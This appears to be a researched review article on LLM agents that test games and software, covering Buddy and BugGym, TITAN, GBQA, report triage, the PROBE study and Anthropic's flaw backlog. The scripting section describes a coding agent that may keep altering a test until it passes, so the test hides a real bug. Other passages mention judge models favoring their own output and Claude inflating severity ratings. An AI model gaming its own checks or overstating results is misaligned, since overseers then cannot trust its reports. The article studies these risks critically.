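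At each step, the model picks one of about thirty tools. If it picks the tool for talking to a character, game code finds that character, walks the player over and opens the conversation. The game then reports what happened and sends an updated description of the surroundings. If a wall blocked the way, the report shows that the player never arrived, and the model has to try another route.

The model can also write short programs that combine tools. To find a certain kind of enemy, it can look at the map, list likely places, and write a program that visits each one and stops when the enemy appears. A separate tool stores the goal. Whenever the model stops before marking the goal complete, the software prompts it to continue, so it can work for an hour or more without human intervention.

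Buddy mostly reads the game's internal data, such as the player's health, the requirements of the current quest and the names of nearby characters. It can also take screenshots, and tends to when it gets stuck. Maniar and Banatt limited how far the agent can sense things so that it has to explore. They contrast this with Voyager, an earlier *Minecraft* agent whose search tool could locate iron ore 20 blocks underground, where no player could see it.

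Reading internal data makes the game much easier for a language model to play, but the model then skips some of what a player does. If the button for starting a conversation stopped working, Buddy's tool might still open the conversation, and the agent would miss the bug. Maniar and Banatt accept this limitation in exchange for a cheaper and faster tester. They also think that agents that work from the screen, with specially trained controls, are better suited to action games that need fast reactions.

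### Completing the game

In the main test, the instruction was "win the game", and a complete run had to pass 18 milestones in two series of quests. Maniar and Banatt list 14 runs with six models, 12 of them complete. The other two stopped after 13 and 14 milestones. The complete runs took between 22 minutes and just over two and a half hours.

The median run with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, cost $0.69, though there were only three runs. All three completed the game. The larger GPT-6 Astra completed it in both of its runs, at a median cost of $13.60, about twenty times as much. The software around the model also affected the cost. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 16.6 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in one program and 56.6 million in another, but each figure comes from a single run, so some of the difference could be chance.

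In all these runs, the player was invincible and won every battle instantly. Such runs can show that the quests connect properly, but not that a player who can die would survive them. Maniar and Banatt argue that players can easily overcome difficult battles in Dogwood by gaining experience first.

They also describe one run with normal combat, in which GPT-6 Astra completed the main quest in about 40 minutes without dying. After beating one group of bandits, the agent had 42 of its 110 health points left when more arrived. It escaped on its fourth attempt, with 5 points left. It then went back to the castle, bought a helmet and some throwable poison, hired two allies and won the second fight comfortably.

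In an earlier fight in the same run, the agent wrote a program that kept attacking a skeleton it had already killed. It noticed the mistake and corrected the program, but a less careful agent might have reported that the game's attack was broken. Much of the difficulty in using language models as testers is telling the game's bugs from the agent's own mistakes.

A short personality description can change how Buddy plays. An agent told to win through heroic conquest fought the Goblin King, while one told to avoid unnecessary conflict ended the game through diplomacy. This lets a studio try several routes through a quest without writing new code. Maniar and Banatt don't claim that these personalities behave like real players, so the personalities can't replace King's agents for predicting how many people will fail a level.

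### Tickets and planted bugs

When something seems wrong, Buddy files a ticket with the expected behavior, the observed behavior and whether the problem blocks progress. The software adds the player's position, the state of the quest, the time and the latest screenshot. Many tickets from Dogwood concerned the navigation mesh, the map of walkable ground that computer-controlled characters use to plan their routes. In one run, the agent got stuck between a cart and a large rock, tried several ways out, freed itself and went on with the quest. The ticket was still useful because other characters could get stuck in the same place.

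To measure how many bugs Buddy misses, Maniar and Banatt built BugGym, a set of 48 quest scenarios based on Dogwood. Each scenario has a clean version and a version with one planted bug, which makes 96 trials for each model. Thirty-seven of the planted bugs break the game's mechanics, progress or recorded state. In one category, the game lets the player destroy an item required for a quest, which can cause a softlock. The other 11 are design problems, such as a quest log that gives away a twist.

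Some of these problems are hard to recognize even for an agent that encounters them. If an item should appear after 50% of fights but a typo makes it 0.5%, a player will need 200 fights on average instead of two. An agent that gives up after ten fights without the item can't be sure there is a bug, because about one player in a thousand would have the same result at the intended rate.

After each trial, a judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checks the tickets. It can read the list of planted bugs, the game's code and the full record of what the agent did, none of which the agent could see except its own actions. It matches each ticket to a planted bug, accepts it as a real bug that nobody planted, rejects it as false or leaves it unresolved. Maniar and Banatt then calculate

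recall = planted bugs found / 48

precision = accepted tickets / all tickets

Recall counts each bug once, however many tickets mention it. The table gives the results as whole numbers, which follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Planted bugs found | Other bugs found | Tickets | False | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 3 | 36 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 10 | 74 | 2 | 1 |
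| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 11 | 67 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 10 | 56 | 6 | 0 |

The best models found 65% of the planted bugs, though with only 48 bugs, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The judge accepted 98.5% of GPT-6 Astra's tickets. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon could play for 45 minutes per trial and the other two models for 30, so the extra time may explain some of their lead.

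Many accepted tickets were repeats. GPT-6 Astra's 66 accepted tickets described 42 different bugs, and GPT-6.1 Sol's 71 described 36. Maniar and Banatt removed duplicates only within each trial, so an unplanned bug that appeared in ten trials could produce ten tickets, which a studio would have to merge.

The low number of false tickets also depends on what the judge counted. The judge left out tickets about faults in Buddy's own tools, but a studio's staff would still have to recognize and discard those tickets. It also worked from saved records without replaying the game. Checking tickets about planted bugs was fairly easy because the judge could compare each one with a description of the bug. Its errors probably matter most for the other tickets, where it had no such description and had to decide whether the behavior was a fault.

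GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the four models tested. Luo and colleagues cite research in which language models acting as evaluators preferred their own output. Such a preference is not obvious here, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored below GPT-6 Astra on both recall and precision. A check by human testers would be more reassuring, but Maniar and Banatt report none.

### From planted bugs to real ones

Planted bugs are useful because their total is known. BugGym has exactly 48, but nobody knows how many accidental bugs Dogwood contains. An old method in software testing estimates that number from the share of planted bugs found. GPT-6 Astra found 65% of the planted bugs and 11 accidental ones. If it found the same share of both, there should be about 17 accidental bugs (11/0.65), with about six still undiscovered.

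However, accidental bugs may be harder to find than planted ones. People have to think of the bugs they plant, so planted bugs tend to resemble known ones. Each planted bug in BugGym also belongs to a particular quest, and the agent starts the trial knowing who gives that quest and where. In a full game, it would first have to go to the right place. But an accidental bug that appears in both versions of a quest gives the agent two chances to notice it.

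The total number of bugs can also be estimated without planting any, by comparing what two testers find. GPT-6 Astra found 11 accidental bugs and Gemini 4 Argon found 10. If nine of them were the same, the estimated total would be 11 × 10/9, or about 12, and the two models would seem to have found nearly all of them. If only three were the same, the estimate would be about 37. Maniar and Banatt don't report the overlap. Even a large overlap would be weak evidence that few bugs remain if both models tend to miss the same kinds of bug.

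The team that included NetEase developers tested its agents on real bugs instead of invented ones, and the best agents found only 23% of the bugs. The games and agents were too different from Riot's to attribute the gap to the type of bug alone, but a studio should be cautious about expecting 65% in its own game.

### TITAN against professional testers

The evaluation of TITAN, an earlier language-model tester, also used real bugs. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, published in September 2025, describes tests on two commercial online role-playing games, one five years old and the other ten. The team chose ten quests from each and used bugs that the developers had recorded over six months.

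TITAN ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the surrounding software gave the model a good deal of help. For example, the software described health under 20% as "low" and recommended about five actions at a time. After 20 actions without progress, the model stopped to review whether it had made a mistake or the game was broken. Other checks covered crashes and actions that took far longer than usual.

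The published detection rates are 82% for TITAN, 45.5% for Wuji (the system trained by reinforcement learning) and 18% for human testers. The accompanying text describes these as shares of nine bugs, but 45.5% of nine isn't possible, since four out of nine is 44% and five is 56%. All three rates fit a total of 11 bugs, which would mean TITAN found nine, Wuji five and the human testers two.

These rates also cover only the first game. In the second, TITAN found six bugs, but two tables give different counts for Wuji and the human testers. In one table, Wuji found four bugs and the human testers found three. In the other, Wuji found two and the human testers found one. TITAN comes first in both tables, but its lead over Wuji could be either two bugs or four.

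The 18% for human testers comes from three experienced professionals who had not tested these games before. They completed every quest, while TITAN completed 95%, but on average they visited only 27% of the recorded states in the first game and 41% in the second. TITAN visited more than 70% in both. The testers were trying to finish efficiently and had few attempts (three according to the method description, five according to the results).

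People hunting for bugs would probably have left the direct route more often. The developers also had reports of all these bugs already, so existing methods had found every one of them. The comparison supports only the claim that TITAN found more of them than three newcomers did in a few playthroughs.

Wuji may have been at a disadvantage too. It had at most 60 minutes to learn and test each quest, whereas each run in the NetEase experiment lasted 12 hours. The short limit is realistic for a studio that changes its quests every day, but the test doesn't measure how well Wuji would do with enough training.

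The four new bugs are better evidence that TITAN is useful, because these games had been on sale for years. One bug let the player pass through walls and floors because the file with their collision data was missing. Another froze the game when the player used a certain item with an on-screen button. Wuji always used that item from the inventory, which worked. A third marked a quest as complete after five kills when the instructions required six. This is easy to miss, because a player who kills all six sees nothing unusual.

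About 30% of TITAN's alarms were false, mostly because of errors in turning the game's data into descriptions for the model. When the team removed that step and gave the model raw data, TITAN completed 72% of the quests in the first game instead of 96% and found six bugs instead of nine. Removing the recommended actions or the pauses for review did less harm.

TITAN has since entered use in eight commercial testing operations, though no figures are available on what it has found there.

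### GBQA and an answer key written by agents

A public benchmark lets researchers run more models on the same test. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, April 2026) offers 30 small browser games, written by AI agents, with 124 known bugs. In CASTLE, a text adventure set in a haunted manor, the player must combine three pieces of a key, but one of the game's bugs lets the player make the key from two.

Jiang and colleagues tested 22 model versions, allowing each 50 to 500 steps per game. In one setting, the agent had only what a player would see, and in the other it also had the design documents and source code. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, running in a mode that lets it reason at length before acting. The table shows how many of the 124 bugs it found.

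| Steps per game | As a player | With documents and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 21 (17%) | 31 (25%) |
| 100 | 29 (23%) | 43 (35%) |
| 200 | 36 (29%) | 51 (41%) |
| 500 | 44 (35%) | 60 (48%) |

An agent given documents and code found 31 bugs in its first 50 steps and only 29 more in the next 450. It found about as many bugs in 100 steps as an agent without them found in 500. The documents and code give the agent something to compare the game with, such as a rule that the key needs three pieces. The agent received both together, so we can't tell from the results which helped more.

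More steps mainly helped the agent find hard bugs. It found most of the easy ones, such as a room description that mentions a hidden item, within about 300 steps, but was still finding hard ones near the 500-step limit. The hard bugs require it to remember something from much earlier in the game and notice a contradiction.

The best recall was therefore 48.39%, but the 124 bugs in the answer key all came from a testing agent's reports. The agent played the games while they were under construction and reported possible bugs. If it found too few in a game, the software made that game more complicated and the agent tried again. Three professional testers then checked all 378 reports, accepting 124 and rejecting 254.

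The answer key contains only bugs that an agent had already found. Suppose a game has ten bugs and the first agent reported four, which become the answer key. If another agent finds two of those four and one of the six unlisted bugs, its published recall is 2/4, or 50%, although it found 3 of 10, or 30%. Claude Opus 4.6's 48.39% is therefore probably higher than the share of all bugs in these games that it found. Calculating the true share would require a separate search by people or a different kind of agent.

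The same feature will make the benchmark less useful as models improve. A better model might find subtle bugs that the first agent missed but would get no credit for them. BugGym handles this better by counting such bugs separately.

Two-thirds of the first agent's reports were wrong, compared with about 30% for TITAN and at most 11% in BugGym. These rates don't establish steady progress, because they come from different games and models, and BugGym used a language model to judge reports while GBQA used people. Jiang and colleagues score the tested models only on recall because they consider a missed bug worse than a false report, which a reviewer can filter out. Under that rule, an agent that files a thousand reports and finds 60 bugs scores the same as one that files 60 reports, all correct.

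The scores also come from models of different ages. GPT-4o was more than a year old when TITAN's results appeared, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The BugGym results from November 2026 involve much newer models. An agent in BugGym looks for one planted bug in a quest it has been sent to, while an agent in GBQA searches a whole game for several, so the difference between 48% and 65% is not a reliable measure of seven months' improvement.

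### Square Enix, Capcom and agents that watch the screen

Large publishers have begun to adopt such agents, but they have more often published their plans and how many hours their agents have run than results. The Japanese publisher Square Enix said in a November 2025 report, quoted in VGC's *Square Enix says it wants generative AI to be doing 70%*, that it wants to "automate 70% of QA and debugging tasks" by the end of 2027 (QA, or quality assurance, is the industry's name for this kind of testing). The project's team has more than ten members, including researchers from the University of Tokyo.

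If the automated tasks are short, repetitive checks, 70% of the tasks could take up much less than 70% of the testers' time. The goal also doesn't include a target for the share of bugs that the automated tests should find.

Square Enix has since shown a tester based on Google's Gemini models. Automaton's *Square Enix debuts AI-powered QA testing platform* (2026) reports on a presentation by Takeshi Aramaki, who manages the publisher's AI and engine development. The agent analyzes the game's screen, works out what is happening and moves the controller by itself. Aramaki said developers also needed an AI that could listen to the game's sounds. His video showed the agent checking the in-game map and walking around, but he gave no figures for bugs found or missed. The Japanese government is subsidizing a Square Enix platform meant to automate everything from designing tests to checking text,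 and Automaton thinks this is very likely the same tool.

Capcom also uses Gemini. Google Cloud's *How Capcom Is Leading the Way for Enterprise Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that play for more than 30,000 hours a month, including in *Monster Hunter Stories 3*. That is equivalent to running about 41 copies of a game nonstop. At that rate, the half a million hours of testing that EA's staff estimated for *Battlefield V* would take about 17 months. Some of Capcom's agents check the picture for faults, while others use past data to predict where a game is likely to break and send test bots there. But Google sells the technology, and its account doesn't give the number of bugs found or false reports.

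An agent that works from the screen can find faults that Buddy's tools would hide, such as a dead button, unreadable text or a missing texture. Its task is also harder. In a horror game, for example, it has to tell a corridor that is dark on purpose from one with a broken lamp. Luo and colleagues cite a test in which a model given a single prompt looked for visual faults in 41 hours of industry footage. On average, only half of what it flagged in a video was a real fault.

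These agents also still play worse than people. Luo and colleagues summarize a 2026 test on 20 games in which agents that used the screen had success rates of 68% to 76% with ten attempts allowed, compared with 92% for people. The agents struggled mostly with timing and small buttons. In another 2026 test, agents searching 3D worlds for faults succeeded on about 55% of tasks, compared with 83% for human testers.

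### When a script is the better tester

After Buddy has completed a quest once, Maniar and Banatt turn the run into a script that can repeat it without a language model. The script is a hierarchical task network, which divides a goal into smaller tasks. Each task has a test for whether it is complete and one or more ways of doing it. For example, "win the game" might contain "get the amulet", which in turn contains "talk to the priest" and "open the chest".

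The conversion works in four steps:

1. A coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra receives the record of the successful run, along with information from the game's code about quests, characters and items.
2. It leaves out the exploring, the screenshots and anything else that doesn't need repeating, and writes the rest as a tree of tasks. The tree can use 22 kinds of action and 32 kinds of check.
3. It runs the script in the game and looks at where it fails.
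4. It repairs the failed task and continues until the script reaches the original goal.

Early scripts failed because they sent the player to where a character had stood during the first run, but the character had since moved. Finished scripts check the game's current state before each action. One of them completes the whole game in 7.6 minutes.

Speed is a stronger reason for doing this than money, at least in a game as small as Dogwood. Rare's build server tests *Sea of Thieves* about 72 times a day. Running GPT-5.6 Luna through Dogwood that often would cost only around $50 a day, but its three runs took 38, 72 and 116 minutes, much longer than the 20 minutes between Rare's builds. Cost would also matter in a larger game, where testing 1,000 quests at $0.69 each on every build would cost nearly $50,000 a day.

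Scripts are also more predictable. An agent that completes a working quest 95% of the time, TITAN's average across its 20 quests, has only a 36% chance of completing 20 working quests in a row. Almost two-thirds of runs of 20 quests would contain a failure caused by the agent. At Rare, where a failed test stops everybody from adding new work, such an agent would halt development. A team could repeat each failed quest, but that would take even more time.

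For faults that someone can define precisely, a programmed check is usually also a better oracle than a model. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment on 100 games built by AI agents, in which people had labeled each behavior as correct or faulty. Programmed checks had a balanced accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 78.4% for a model that watched video of the games. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on correct and on faulty behavior, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The model did better at rating how games looked, and its scores agreed fairly closely with people's. Luo and colleagues take this as support for using programmed checks for mechanics and models that have been compared with human judges for presentation.

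Programmed checks can also set up a situation directly instead of playing up to it, as Rare's skeleton tests do. This isolates one rule and takes seconds, but it can't reveal that the player has no way to reach that situation, which is one of the faults Riot built Buddy to find.

Converting a run into a script loses some of what made the language model useful. Buddy might file a ticket about a character floating above the ground. The script will talk to that character and move on, because it checks only for progress through the quest. It also follows one successful route, so a script that fights the Goblin King won't catch a bug in the diplomatic ending.

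The repair step can hide bugs, because the coding agent keeps changing the script until it works and may not know whether the script or the game was at fault. If a door fails to open because of a bug and the agent finds a way around it, the saved test will pass on every later build while the door stays broken. A developer could guard against this by reviewing each repair and running the scripts on BugGym's faulty quests to count how many of those quests the scripts fail. Maniar and Banatt report only that the scripts can complete the objectives, not how many bugs they catch.

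## Sorting what agents report, and the PROBE study

GPT-6 Astra filed 67 tickets in BugGym, which one person could read in an afternoon. A studio that runs such an agent on every build of a large game could soon have thousands of tickets, many of them repeats or mistakes. Professional testers rejected two-thirds of the reports considered for GBQA's answer key. People can spend longer sorting an agent's reports than the agent spent testing.

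### From a ticket to a repair

Suppose an agent reports that a game crashed when the player opened the map while swimming. Triage takes this ticket through five steps:

1. Reproduce the fault. A tester repeats the agent's actions on the same version of the game. If the game doesn't crash again, the fault may depend on chance or timing, or the agent's own tools may have caused it.
2. Merge duplicates. Forty other tickets may describe the same crash, including some from agents that opened a different menu.
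3. Rate severity and frequency, which are how much harm the fault does when it happens and how many players it is likely to affect.
4. Assign the fault to someone who can repair it. Here that could be the programmer responsible for the map, for swimming or for the graphics.
5. Fix the fault or accept it. Studios sometimes release games with faults they know about, because a repair can take too long or break something else.

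It makes sense to merge the obvious duplicates first, so that nobody has to reproduce the same crash 41 times. Crashes are the easiest faults to merge because each one leaves a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when the program stopped. *GPTrace* (2025) describes a simple, common method that converts each trace into a short code and groups the crashes with the same code. Tools that use the whole trace can split one fault into several, because players may reach the map from different menus, while tools that use only the last few functions to run can merge different faults that fail in the same shared function. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) shows that even a long match can be misleading, using two crash reports from Eclipse, a program for writing software, that share 27 functions in a row but come from different bugs.

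Duplicates can make up most of the reports. According to *TraceSim* (2020), 72% of the crash reports for the IntelliJ Platform, which is software for programmers, were duplicates. A softlock or a floating character leaves no stack trace, so a person or a language model has to find duplicates by comparing written descriptions.

Microsoft's *From Crash to Resolution* (2025) recommends rating crash frequency by dividing the number of crashes by the number of monthly players. Ten thousand crashes is one for every 5,000 players in a game with 50 million players, but one for every five in a game with 50,000. Before release there are no players to count, and an agent's crashes may be a poor guide to how often players would crash, because a bot that opens the map every ten seconds will make a rare crash look common.

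### What studios publish

Games companies publish very little about triage. The fullest account is *Crash Report Prioritization for Large-Scale Scheduled Launches* (Weeraddana, Habchi and McIntosh, 2025), from Ubisoft, the publisher of *Assassin's Creed*. It describes a system that groups crashes by stack trace and records whether each report came from a player, an employee or a bot.

Researchers compared how often each type of crash in one big-budget game happened to staff and bots before release with how often it happened to players afterwards. The two sets of counts had very different distributions. This doesn't show whether the same types of crash were the most common in both periods, but a studio would be unwise to treat its pre-release counts as a forecast of how often players will experience each type.

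Most types of crash affected few players. A minority spread to many, either straight after launch or after staying rare for a while. To predict which ones would spread, the team used crashes from an older Ubisoft game built on the same engine. A language model converted each stack trace into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the system flagged any new crash whose numbers almost matched those of a crash that had spread in the older game. It flagged 53% of the crash types that appeared before release and later spread, and these were more frequent than the ones it missed. The method requires a similar older game and works only for crashes.

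Other accounts are much less detailed. GDC Vault, an archive of talks by game developers, lists a Ubisoft presentation on automatic bug reports and "smart bug assignation", but its summary includes no results. Game Developer's *How Media Molecule squashed its open bug counts* (2018) mentions tools that prevent duplicate reports but gives no numbers. BetaHub, which sells software for handling bug reports, says in an advertisement that duplicates among players' reports fell by 50–70% at Ghost Ship Games, the studio behind *Deep Rock Galactic*. No studio seems to have published how many of its agents' reports were wrong, were duplicates or led to a repair.

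The part of triage that agents most need automated may also be the hardest to automate. *TianoForge* (2026) tested language models on bug reports for firmware, the software that starts a computer. The system took about 7 minutes on average. People took 260 hours, but most of that was probably waiting, since 260 hours is almost 11 full days. Recognizing invalid reports was the hardest task, and the only version of the system that recognized any caught a quarter of them.

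### Comparing agents with maintainers

The best measurements of how agents' reports compare with what people fix come from ordinary software. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 open-source projects, including a PDF viewer and a map-drawing library, as they stood on January 1, 2025. It then examined the 13,254 changes made over the next 18 months by the projects' maintainers (the people who look after the code). Language models picked out the changes that fixed bugs already present on the starting date, which gave a reference set of 2,457 bugs.

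Unlike the bugs in BugGym, these were not invented, and unlike those in GBQA, they did not depend on a testing agent finding them first. The team checked 100 of the bugs by hand and rejected 12 as mistakes. If 12% of the whole set is wrong, a measured recall of 21% would be about 24% after correction.

The agents received the old version of each project, without its later history or access to the internet. When Paina and colleagues asked an agent to check a whole project in one session, it found under 1% of the reference bugs. They divided the projects into 740 groups of files and started a new session for each group, which raised recall roughly tenfold. Much of the gain came from making the agent look at every part of the project. Dividing the projects alone raised GPT-5.6 Luna's recall from 0.9% to 5.8%, and recall reached 7.6% when each session also received a description of the project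 and the relevant code.

A language model compared the agents' findings with the reference bugs. It matched a finding to a bug if fixing the cause of one would also fix the other, and it agreed closely with experts on a test set. Unlike in BugGym, a finding counts towards precision only if it matches a reference bug. The table shows five of the 14 combinations of model and reasoning effort.

| Model and reasoning effort | Findings | Recall | Precision | Cost |
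| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |

No combination exceeded 20.8% recall or 8.1% precision. Extra reasoning mostly increased the number of findings rather than their quality. From GPT-5.6 Luna's lowest reasoning setting to its highest, its number of findings and its recall both grew by a factor of 3.3. The study didn't include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models, which may do better.

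The best recall is close to the 23% that the best agents reached on real bugs from NetEase's games. This is another reason not to expect agents to reach BugGym's 65% when the bugs aren't planted.

### Why low precision doesn't mean false reports

A finding counts as a match only if maintainers fixed that bug within 18 months. A real bug that they fixed later, or never, therefore lowers precision as much as a false report does. At a precision of 7%, the other 93% of findings may include real bugs.

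Paina and colleagues therefore took 100 findings from each of nine models and asked a panel of judge models to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. The panel judged 85% of the findings valid. Of 100 typical findings, about 7 match a bug that the maintainers fixed, 78 are other real bugs and 15 are wrong. The share of valid findings ranged from 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 64% for Claude Sonnet 5.

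The 85% may be a little high, though most of the findings were real bugs. One of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, confirming 103, rejecting 34 and remaining unsure about 43. Of the findings the researcher could decide, 75% were judged valid, compared with 86% for the panel on the same sample. In all nine outright disagreements, the panel accepted a finding that the researcher rejected.

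Precision is low partly because the reference set leaves out bugs that maintainers haven't fixed yet. Paina and colleagues used the rate at which old bugs were still turning up in the fixes to estimate that maintainers will have fixed between 5,200 and 9,400 bugs from the original version within five to ten years. An agent that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision of 26% to 47%, because the reference set contains only 2,457 of them. The agents' precision was still far below that. The researchers estimate that more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings would remain unfixed after ten years at the current pace.

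The agents also tended to find different kinds of bug. Paina and colleagues sorted all the bugs into 33 types, and these five show the contrast:

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong calculation or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Failure on an empty, zero or similar value | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No code for one kind of supported input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
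| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect description of what types of data the code accepts | 4.5% | 1.1% |

Anyone who reads the code closely can see a loop that stops one item too early, but users may never notice the result. If a program claims to support three date formats and handles only two, the first person to try the third will probably complain. An agent reading the code would have to notice that the code for the third format is missing. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only on a particular platform or software version (10.8%, compared with 4.7% for agents) or that somebody has to see on the screen (3.8%, compared with 0.7%).

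Paina and colleagues think the difference in bug types reflects what matters to maintainers. If maintainers left bugs unfixed only for lack of time, the unfixed bugs should resemble the fixed ones. But maintainers also can't fix bugs they don't know about, and we can't tell from past fixes what they would have done with the agents' reports.

The agents in PROBE mainly read code, whereas most game-testing agents play the game. Paina and colleagues suggest that testing software in the way people use it could find more of the bugs that maintainers fix. If so, agents such as Buddy would have an advantage, but nobody has yet run a comparable study on games.

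### Estimating how many bugs remain

Estimating the number of undiscovered bugs from the overlap between two searches is called capture-recapture, a method that biologists also use to count animals. For two lists of bugs with A and B entries, the formula is

total = A × B / overlap

The maintainers fixed 2,457 bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run reported 8,285 findings. If 85% of those are valid, the run found about 7,040 real bugs. The two lists share 512 bugs. The estimated total is therefore 2,457 × 7,040 / 512, or about 34,000 bugs, of which some 25,000 would be on neither list.

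This calculation assumes that the agent was as likely to find a bug the maintainers fixed as any other bug. Suppose a program has 10,000 bugs, half of them calculation errors and half missing cases. The agent finds 50% of the calculation errors and 10% of the missing cases, and the maintainers do the reverse.

| | Calculation errors | Missing cases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs in the program | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
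| Bugs the agent finds | 2,500 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Bugs the maintainers fix | 500 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Bugs on both lists | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The formula gives 3,000 × 3,000 / 500, or 18,000 bugs, nearly twice the real number. If the maintainers had instead favored calculation errors as strongly as the agent did, the lists would have shared 1,300 bugs and the estimate would have been about 6,900, which is too low.

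In this example, applying the formula to each type of bug separately gives the right answer. That wouldn't be enough for PROBE, because the agents and maintainers also found different bugs within each type. In the median type, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped 6.3 times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes.

Estimates from two runs of the same agent, by contrast, are too low. A typical run of GPT-5.6 Luna produced about 2,640 different findings, 57% of which also appeared in another run. The formula gives a total of about 4,600, but ten runs together produced 7,472 different findings.

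Paina and colleagues' own estimate, based on how quickly maintainers fix old bugs, has no reliable upper limit either. Three curves that fit the 18 months of data fairly well imply that maintainers would eventually fix 13,000, 15,000 or 748,000 bugs.

Repeated runs are more useful for deciding which reports to read first. Findings that appeared in all ten runs had a precision of 10.5%, compared with 7.0% for an average run. The improvement is modest and requires merging the runs first. A language model reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472 by judging about 180,000 pairs, for $1,007.

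### The backlog of AI-found security flaws

PROBE compares agents' reports with repairs that maintainers were making anyway. Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software shows what happens when people receive such reports in large numbers. Six outside security firms check some of the findings before Anthropic sends them to maintainers. It sends others without that check, including to maintainers who ask for them. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals, which stood as follows on November 2:

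| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and has confirmed flaws it lacked the capacity to report. Repairs are slow too. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* says serious flaws take about two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

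*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower number of repairs. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report, in which 217 entries have the status "fixed" and 4,866 more have been reported. According to *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), a German article, the higher count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, but only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. By the higher count, maintainers have repaired 12% of the reported flaws.

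That share and the backlog are both rising. Maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%) by May 22, according to figures that Openwall (2026) quotes from the same site. The number of unrepaired flaws rose from about 1,500 in May to about 4,460 in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the critical review behind Poireault's article, shows that Anthropic added nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries after September 8.

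VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, also notes that duplicates jumped from 2 to 1,670 in the same two months. It suggests that other people found the flaws while the reports were waiting. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic had reported many of these to maintainers before noticing they were repeats, so some maintainers had to merge the reports themselves.

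The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. They reviewed only a sixth of all the findings, and the confirmed ones include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was assessing 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones. Nine were still undecided. One project can't establish the overall rate, but rejecting those 19 reports took work. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

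Severity ratings don't solve this problem if an agent rates nearly every flaw as severe. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

KIberblick also runs a small AI search. It checks every finding and prepares a demonstration before contacting anyone, and it says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports to 15 projects. It sent about as many reports per project as Anthropic did (8 versus an average of 7.5), so that doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. The extra checking may have helped, but KIberblick is describing its own work, and its projects may have been easier to fix or their maintainers may have had more time to respond.

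## Defects that reached players in Cyberpunk 2077 and New World

A player who runs into a fault can't tell whether the studio missed it or had a report of it in a backlog. The studio needs to know which, because a better testing agent helps only with faults that nobody has found. If the staff already have more reports than they can act on, the agent will mostly add to the backlog.

Escaped defects are faults that were present at release and that users then encountered. Defects escape in three ways, and a studio could often tell which one applied to a fault by looking it up in its own bug database.

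| Route | In the database on release day | What might have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody found it | No report | A wider search or a better oracle |
| Someone found it, but it ranked low | An open report with a low rating | A better estimate of how many players it would harm |
| Someone found it, and the game shipped to meet a date | An open report with a high rating | More time, or a smaller game |

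One way to separate the last two is to ask whether the studio would have fixed the fault if it had another month. If not, the fault ranked low. Sometimes that ranking is a mistake, as with Oko, the *Magic* card whose strength its designers underestimated.

### Cyberpunk 2077

*Cyberpunk 2077* is a role-playing game set in a crowded future city, made by the Polish company CD Projekt. The company planned to release it in April 2020 but delayed it three times and released it on December 10. According to Bloomberg's *Inside Cyberpunk 2077's Disastrous Rollout* (2021), the game sold 13 million copies in ten days. It had problems on PCs, and it ran so badly on the older PlayStation 4 and Xbox One consoles that Sony removed it from the PlayStation Store and offered refunds.

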